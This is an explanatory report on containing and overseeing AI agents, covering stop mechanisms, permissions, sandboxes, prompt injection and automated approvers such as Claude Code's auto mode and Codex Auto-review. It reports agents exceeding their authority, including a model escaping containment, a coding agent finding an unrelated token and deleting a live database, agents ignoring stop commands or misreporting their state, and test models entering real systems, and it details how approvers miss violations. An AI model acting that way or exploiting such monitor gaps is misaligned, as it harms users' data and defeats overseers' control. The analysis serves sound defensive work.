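TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An agent acting every two seconds would take 4,500 actions in that time.

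OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. In its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the breach, but detection alone did not end it. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out its controls for later work, which combine isolated environments with monitoring and safeguards that block actions.

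OpenAI also has a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent acting every two seconds could take about 17 more actions in that time.

Seventeen actions are far fewer than 4,500, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or program has decided to stop the job. In the September incident, the alert and its acknowledgement took up to 18 minutes, so even with an immediate decision and a working 35-second halt, the agent could have taken about 557 actions. The halt would account for only 3% of the total delay, so further improvements would have to come mainly from faster detection.

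A rule can shorten the decision by setting a default in advance. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI would halt a flagged process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This keeps an agent from running indefinitely while an alert is unresolved, but an agent that acts every two seconds could still take 900 actions in 30 minutes.

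Whether to stop first and investigate later depends on how much harm the delay could do. Suppose an alert has probability p of being correct, an investigation takes t minutes, and an agent that really is causing harm does h units of damage per minute. Letting it run during the investigation has an expected cost of pht. If stopping it needlessly costs S, stopping first is better when:

pht > (1 − p)S

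Suppose one alert in ten is correct, an investigation takes 30 minutes and a needless stop wastes an hour of the agent's work. Stopping the agent before investigating is better if each minute of a real problem destroys more than 18 minutes' worth of work. A coding agent making poor but reversible edits probably falls below this threshold. An agent sending out confidential data could easily exceed it, which would justify stopping it immediately even though most alerts are false.

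The stop mechanism also needs to fail safely. OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to cut off the models' output if Control Room itself fails. A fault may therefore interrupt useful work, but it shouldn't leave researchers with models they cannot stop. OpenAI would still have to test the whole process from alert to shutdown, because defects can go unnoticed until someone needs to stop a model.

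OpenAI also limits what an agent can do before the halt takes effect. Training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). In an isolated environment, 17 extra actions may only spoil a training run, but an agent with access to a company's live database could destroy it with one action.

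## Permissions and the limits on what an agent can do

A limit set before the agent starts does not depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. Wang and colleagues, who classified the 695 incidents, observe that control tends to rely more on such limits as agents become more autonomous, because users get fewer chances to correct an agent during the task.

A user who doesn't want an agent to delete anything from a shared server can tell it not to, or can give it an account that can't delete anything there. The instruction is text in the prompt, so it works only if the model follows it every time it chooses an action. The account restriction is a permission, a technically enforced rule on what an agent can read, change or send, so the server blocks a deletion even if the model requests it.

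### When an instruction is the only limit

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that the Meta director whose agent ignored her stop commands had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction seems to have been lost when the software condensed the emails to fit the model's working memory. If the agent had only had read-only access to the account, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

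In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing blocks them. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overreach and ran each task with four models, three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something outside its instructions. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, harness and effort to 26.6% for the worst. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing confidential code.

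Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, than when the task contained malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%). The tasks recreate situations where agents had already gone wrong, so agents probably overstep less often in everyday use. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs, though agents that ask may be more cautious in general.

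Stating explicitly what an agent may do can greatly reduce overstepping. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless programming tasks in two versions. The agent never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was authorised to do, but it did in 17.1% of runs when that statement was removed. Product design also matters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers this experiment, notes that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's coding agent overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

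It therefore makes sense for users to write down their limits. But Qu and colleagues suspect that the agent was checking its actions against the written statement instead of working out the limits from the task. If so, the statement gives little protection against actions the user forgot to list.

### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes their related rule that "the default situation is lack of access". But a coding agent installed on a programmer's work computer can usually use the same files, passwords and network connections as the programmer. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds that an agent is typically allowed to do everything a tool can do, such as read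 and write the whole file system, when it needs only the files of one project.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels. For an agent that pays invoices, the designer can decide whether the agent sees the payment tool at all, whether the current step needs it, and which recipients and amounts the tool accepts. The designer can also limit how much account data the model receives and how much of its access the agent can pass to a helper agent.

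Agents don't reliably restrict themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on jobs that a less powerful tool could do, with more powerful tools also available. Six of the eleven chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). Others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did so in less than 10%. Many agents switched to more powerful tools after weaker ones failed repeatedly.

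### The PocketOS deletion

This is roughly what happened at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding product, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the systems for testing changes, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

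To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single web request that deleted the live database and the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, dates the deletion to 24 April and reports that the volume had the same name in staging and in the live system.

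The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing them from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway restored the data from its separate off-site backups. The restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

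The agent had written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands that the user had not requested, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted. But an agent could have obeyed the quoted rule and still destroyed the data, because the rule covers commands in git, a version control system, and the agent deleted the database through a web request. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits have to be in the systems the agent connects to.

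### Which controls would have saved the database

A sandbox might have prevented the loss when the agent went looking for a token. In an isolated environment with only the task's files, it would not have found a token stored elsewhere on the machine. Such searches are common. In *SNARE* (2026), researchers asked four coding agents to move an old database to a new structure, and all four opened a file of live credentials that they didn't need to read. Sandboxes take time to set up, they don't protect whatever is inside them, and the agent can't use anything the designer forgot to include.

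Once it had the token, the agent needed a command to send the request, and a harness can check commands against a list. A list of forbidden commands rarely interrupts anyone, but it is easy to get around. The agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, but Python and many other programs can send the same request, so they would all have had to be forbidden too. A list of allowed commands blocks everything not on it, so a short one would probably have stopped the deletion. However, it also blocks harmless commands until someone approves them or adds them to the list.

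Permissions are harder to write as broad categories. In the simulated day that Yan gave participants, spending money, sending information and deleting things each included some actions that the user needed and some that went too far. Every action that accessed private data went too far, so this was the only category the user could have banned outright without losing anything.

A designer can also leave a dangerous action out of the agent's tools. In the experiments for *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents never went beyond their delegated task unless the list of available actions included a way to do so. Leaving actions out is practical for an agent that answers customers with a few narrow tools, but most coding agents need a command line, which can do almost anything. Blocking actions also can't prevent harm within the agent's permitted scope. When the researchers blocked actions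 outside the delegated task, agents could still misreport their own state.

Network limits specify which outside addresses the agent can contact. Blocking Railway would have saved the database. But Railway hosted both the staging and the live systems, so an agent with a legitimate reason to contact Railway about staging could have sent the deletion request to the same address. Blocking all outside traffic is safer, but then the agent can't install software or read documentation. Many allowed addresses also let the agent send information as well as read it. For example, an agent that can read a forum may be able to post there.

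PocketOS had separate test and live systems, which is a standard precaution, but the separation failed because one token worked on both. An agent in a test environment can damage the live system if it can find a credential that works there. Running two sets of systems also takes extra money and work, and some faults appear only under live conditions.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies on Railway's behalf that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious. In both accounts, a customer who created a token the easiest way got more access than the work required.

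A narrower token might still not have been enough. A token for managing web domains presumably had to work on the live system, and the three kinds of token that Abdelwahab describes differ in where they work. He doesn't mention one that can change domains but not delete storage. Tokens restricted by operation, which Crane demanded, would have addressed this.

An expiry time would have been a simpler remedy, because a one-hour token would have expired before the agent found it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent never holds a lasting secret. It also recommends deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test couldn't change the system that releases the software. Somebody has to run the credential service, and a long task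 may fail halfway if a credential expires too soon.

Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and users choose which projects the connection covers. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that these limits mean an agent cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One suggestion, typing the volume's name, wouldn't achieve this because an agent could do it too. A code sent to a person's phone would work if the agent couldn't read the messages. But a compulsory confirmation would interrupt programs that release software automatically, which rely on Railway to carry out requests with nobody present.

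### Undo, backups and spending caps

Railway's remedy interferes much less with ordinary work. The company's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay for deletions requested by programs, during which the customer can cancel them. Deletions through Railway's website already had this delay. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent because the request had not gone through the website.

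The delay can be a nuisance for people who do want to delete something. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a customer complained that a volume remained even though every attempt to remove it appeared to succeed. Railway's support bot explained that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period and that nobody could shorten it.

An undo period can also reduce the number of approval prompts. In the earlier calculation, checking before an irreversible action was worthwhile if a mistake would destroy more than 400 steps of work. If someone notices in time and can restore a deleted volume in a few minutes, the loss may fall below that threshold. *DelegationBench* (2026) makes a similar distinction for personal files. An agent asked to clean up a folder can reasonably move a file to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, but permanent deletion is harder to justify. A harness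 could enforce this by turning every deletion into a move to the Trash.

Backups have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. The ones inside the PocketOS volume were deleted with the database, while those that Railway kept elsewhere survived. People also need to know that backups exist and how to restore them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Neither backups nor an undo period can retrieve confidential data that an agent has already sent to someone.

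A spending cap limits how much money an agent can lose. It needs to cover the whole task, because an agent with a limit of $50 per purchase can still spend $5,000 in 100 purchases. A cap doesn't distinguish good purchases from bad ones, so an agent with a $500 budget can waste all of it. If the cap is too low, the agent can't buy what the user needs. The user should therefore base the cap on both the likely cost of the task and the amount they can afford to lose.

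### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a limit it believed it was enforcing was only stated in the model's prompt. The company tests its models' hacking abilities by asking them to break into fictional targets in an environment that is supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such tests, and the company later found a fourth incident. In all four, the model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

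Anthropic did not find the first three incidents until late July, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs, although the earliest dated from April. The fourth, from January, was not discovered until August.

The false statement may have made matters worse, because a model that has been told it is in a sealed simulation has less reason to be careful. The models often treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. It later judged the models more harshly, finding that they had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and were willing to take harmful actions to finish the task. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and an enforced limit of this kind would have worked whether the models were misinformed, reckless or both.

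Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. Before the evaluations begin, testers should also instruct the model to look for a way out of the environment, under close supervision. Prompts should tell the model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. If the environment is misconfigured and the model does have access, the instruction still applies, but a claim that it has none would be misleading.

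Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic therefore recommends monitoring and explicit instructions as well as isolation. Some evaluations need a live connection, so Anthropic can't apply the strictest limit to all of them.

### Prompt injection

Limits on access also matter because an attacker may try to take control of an agent through a prompt injection, like the one hidden in the supplier's note in the invoice case. The model receives web pages, files and tool results in the same text as the user's request, and it may treat any part of that text as an instruction. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests, where a comment in the code or the output of a tool could redirect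 the agent.

An agent is especially vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The agent in the invoice case had all three. It would have had nothing to leak without the invoice data, and the attacker would have had no way to influence it without the note. The data would have stayed inside the company if the agent had had no email or other outside connection.

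A designer who can't guarantee that the model will ignore hidden instructions can therefore remove one of these three elements. For instance, one agent could read suppliers' notes without access to other records and pass only a date and an amount to a second agent. A designer who instead removes the agent's ways of sending data out has to look for less obvious ones, since an agent that can open web pages can put stolen data into the address it requests. Removing them doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the agent delete files.

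Recent models are much harder to fool. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 hidden attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automated approver on. Without it, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer and 19.03% of the time without restrictions.

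These results are encouraging, but 72 scenarios are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection of possible attacks, about 4% of attacks could still work although none of these did. The attacks were also designed to defeat an older Claude model, and a real attacker could adapt them to the current one.

Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that an automated approver might not recognise. In this attack, a software package's instructions include a step to download some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper program steals the user's data. The command looks harmless because downloading a helper is a normal part of programming. Willison prefers to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misdirected the agents.

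### Why permissions decay

People tend to loosen permissions over time. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules almost as broad, for programs such as Python. These two groups had effectively removed the limit on commands. Together they make up nearly half of active users if the percentages are shares of all active users, or about a quarter if they are shares of only those with standing rules.

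The proportion of users with standing rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode, which has since become the default for most subscribers, ignores the broadest rules, but those rules apply again when the user switches modes.

A user may not realise how much a permission rule allows. Someone who is tired of approving test runs might allow every command that begins with "python". That rule also lets the agent run a Python program that deletes files or sends a password to another computer.

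Permissions loosen over time because people notice only when they are too strict. If an agent lacks access it needs, the work stops and the user has an immediate reason to grant it. If an agent has access it doesn't need, everything works normally until an accident or an attack, so the user has little reason to remove it. For example, the PocketOS token caused no visible problem until the agent found it.

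One remedy is to make permissions expire when the task ends, so that someone has to renew the ones that are still useful. A company can also remove any access that its agents haven't used for a month. But both measures create more requests for approval, and users who tire of renewing permissions may look for a way to switch the checks off again.

### What strict limits cost

The main objection to strict limits is that agents are useful because they can deal with problems nobody anticipated. An agent with no internet access and only five permitted commands can't look up an unfamiliar error or install a missing program. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* acknowledges that this flexibility tempts developers to give agents many tools and credentials from the start. Even Crane told ABC News after the deletion that he would continue to use AI every day.

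Strict limits can also push an agent towards more dangerous actions. When a credential mismatch blocked the agent at PocketOS, it found a more powerful credential. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that an exercise is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. A blocked agent therefore needs a safe alternative, such as asking the user for access. The designer also has to consider other actions the agent could try, since blocking one command achieves little if another has the same effect.

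Some controls reduce an agent's usefulness more than others. An off-site backup blocks none of the agent's actions, while a complete network block rules out many tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring how often a control refuses legitimate actions, how much work it creates for users and how long it delays the agent, as well as how many attacks it stops. It finds that researchers have no agreed criteria for this, which makes it hard to compare a strict system with a more permissive one.

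*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a compromise in which an agent's access can change during a task, but more consequential increases are harder to get. A coding agent might read a project freely, receive temporary permission to edit one branch, and need a person's approval before it changes the live system. This would interrupt the user less often than requiring approval for every action. But a careless approval would do more damage, because it could allow a series of actions instead of one.

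## Letting a second model approve actions

Permissions can keep an agent off a server, but the user may not want every action they allow. Approval prompts let the user decide on individual actions, but users often don't read them. Some coding agents now send these decisions to an automated approver instead. The best documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic described in March 2026 and began making the default in August.

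### How auto mode decides

The harness takes each action the agent requests through a fixed order of steps, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out in its current form:

1. If the user has written a rule that covers the action, the harness normally follows it, except for the very broad rules that auto mode ignores.
2. The harness lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder, apart from some protected ones.
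3. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the approver. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the approver looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

In March the approver's default instructions listed more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging and releasing software to live systems. Companies can edit the list and name the services they trust.

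The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's explanations and the tool results. It removes the explanations because an agent that is about to overstep can write a persuasive justification, for instance that the user implicitly agreed earlier, and the approver might accept it. It removes the tool results because prompt injections arrive in them. When Anthropic tried other combinations, the approver caught less overreach if it also saw the explanations and tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

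Hiding tool results from the approver can hide facts it needs to check some actions. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the approver can't check whose job that is, because the owner's name appeared only in a tool result.

When the approver blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, so it usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, no user is there to approve it. In March the harness ended such a run at either limit, but under the current rules it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. That is convenient for overnight work, but it gives an agent that keeps working towards a bad outcome more chances to reach it.

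### Fewer false alarms, more misses

An approver's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. In March Anthropic measured both rates, first for the fast filter alone and then for the two stages together.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
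| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check cleared about 810 of the 850 actions that the filter had wrongly stopped. It also let through about five more of the 52 dangerous actions.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the filter alone would, on average, stop about 850 harmless ones and miss fewer than one of the ten dangerous ones. The two stages together would stop 40 harmless ones and miss between one and two dangerous ones. Adding the second stage therefore prevents nearly 800 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it lets through. Most programmers would probably accept that, but someone whose agent can reach a live database might not.

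The 17% is also based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request was related to the action but didn't authorise it. In other cases, the approver treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

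The current rules require more specific consent. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" does not clear the action unless the user also names the branch. The approval then covers only that one action unless the user says otherwise. This makes the mistake less likely, although a model still has to judge whether a sentence is specific enough. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which seems unwise when vague requests are the approver's main weakness.

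Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks altogether, but arguably worse for people who carefully reviewed every action. The later experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review every action carefully.

### Evidence from ordinary use

In August Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data, and had an AI model score the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

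Selection may explain part of this gap. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If users follow this advice, manual sessions contain more of the work in which an error can score 7. However, Anthropic also found a gap at lower severities, which selection explains less well.

The effect of flagging is harder to rule out, because both percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose six in every thousand sessions cause serious harm in each mode, and the systems flag all six. If they flag 95 of every thousand manual sessions but 250 of every thousand auto mode sessions, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. The result makes it unlikely that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual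 approval, but it can't show that auto mode halves the harm.

Auto mode also changes how much work agents do. Anthropic reports that users on company plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The people who adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway. If auto mode did cause the increase, and harm would otherwise grow in proportion to the work, it has to reduce harm per pull request by more than a fifth to lower total harm.

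At Gusto, a technology company, about 10% of session records since mid-May included a refusal, which Vorwerck cites as evidence that the approver is useful. False alarms could equally explain this figure. At the false-alarm rate from March, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing at least one refusal.

### Tests by outside attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the approver had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the approver more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had not seen. The approver caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both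 sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic could not tune the approver to the second set of attacks, so the improvement probably extends to similar attacks. But Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless actions the hardened approver blocks. Apollo designed the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work.

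The prompt-injection tests by Trajectory Labs are limited evidence that the approver works. All 720 attempts failed in auto mode, but attacks on the latest Claude models almost never succeeded even without the approver, so the result mostly shows that the models themselves had become resistant to these attacks. The tests also may not have covered the attack that Willison described.

### The test that found 81% misses

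The worst figure for auto mode comes from an independent stress test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the permitted scope, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test.

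One reason for the gap is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the approver. When the usual command for deleting old files wasn't available, the agent often edited the records of those files instead, with much the same effect. Ji and colleagues counted these edits because they were interested in the whole system. Among the 160 actions that reached the approver, it missed 70% of the violations and stopped 32% of the harmless actions.

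The larger difference is what counts as a violation. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that somebody had objected to. The stress test's answer key lists the permitted targets for each task, and touching anything else is a violation, even if the request never mentioned the limit.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. The approver in Claude Code missed 13 of 24 violations, the one in Codex missed 78 of 84, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. But 132 of the 143 violations broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the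 user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and a person who saw it would also have had to guess.

The 81% is therefore weak evidence of how often auto mode overrides a user's stated limit. It still shows a weakness, because people make vague requests and agents act on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing (2026)* tested three coding agents on tasks of varying ambiguity, and between 56% and 68% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Anthropic also instructs the approver to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the approver should have stopped many of the actions in the stress test.

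Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. They gave the approvers the same recorded actions again.

| Approver | Misses without the sentence | Misses with it | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
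| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which making an approver stricter or more lenient could not have achieved. The agents benefited even more, attempting no violations in 384 runs when they repeated the whole tasks with the extra sentence. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which users' own statements often won't be.

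The experiment also showed that an approver can judge the same request differently each time. Claude Code's approver judged the same 24 violations three times, with the same requests, and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that resubmits a refused action may therefore get it approved, which makes the limit on repeated refusals more important.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit project files and run local commands without review. A second agent reviews only its requests to act outside the sandbox.

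In an illustration of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A second model reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

The table compares the two systems, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* for the details of how Codex handles refusals.

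| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the approver | Most commands and any change outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the approver reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
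| What happens at the limit | Approval prompts return | The turn ends |
| Misses in the company's own test of overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The miss rates aren't comparable, because artificial cases tend to be more clear-cut. Anthropic's approver also did better on artificial cases, missing 5.7% of attempted data leaks.

Approvers also differ in what they read. Codex's reviewer can read a tool result to find out who owns job 4127, but a prompt injection in that result can then reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 99.3% of artificial injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but their testers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review would not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions,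 which could make a request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

In the test by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer read more but still missed more violations than the other two. When the requests stated their scope, some of its misses turned out to have a different cause. The reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run it rated 30 violations as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. For a company that wants its agents to respect other people's files, this is a flaw in the policy that a better model wouldn't necessarily correct.

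### Shared blind spots

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models to check their own models, so an agent and its approver may overlook the same things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Self-Attribution Bias (2026)* found that a model judges the same action more favourably when it appears to be its own work, and that the effect is largest for incorrect code and harmful actions.

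An obvious remedy is to take the approver from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to estimate the benefit. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim only 1% of the time. In one set of tests on 15 open models, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those levels, both models would accept 4.2% of false claims if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they didn't. If the second model came from the same family but accepted only 5% of false claims,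 both would accept 2.9%. A more accurate approver may therefore help more than one from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues found that both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The models judged simple statements, such as that one number is larger than another, so the figures for agents' actions could be quite different.

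Even two very different models can share a second kind of blind spot, because sometimes neither has the information it needs. An approving model, like a person, can't always tell from a command's text what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes only old build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, where a project file redefines what "clean" means.

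One test of auto mode used an agent and an approver from two different companies, neither of them Anthropic. In 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that concealed something destructive. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with the approver and 71.6% without it. Using models from different companies had not given the approver any way to know what was inside the tool. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% with the approver and 19.7% without it.

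The researchers then kept the same two models but ran each command in a sandbox first and gave the approver a short report of what it had done. If the approver refused, the system restored the earlier state. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with concealed damage, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the others. An important limitation is that the system can't undo an email or a payment, so it blocks outside connections during the sandbox run.

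Yang and colleagues found the same pattern. Replacing Codex's reviewer with a stronger model raised the number of missed violations from 77 to 82 out of 84, because the stronger model had no more information about what the user wanted. Information about the target helped only when the request stated its scope. With the scope stated, models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

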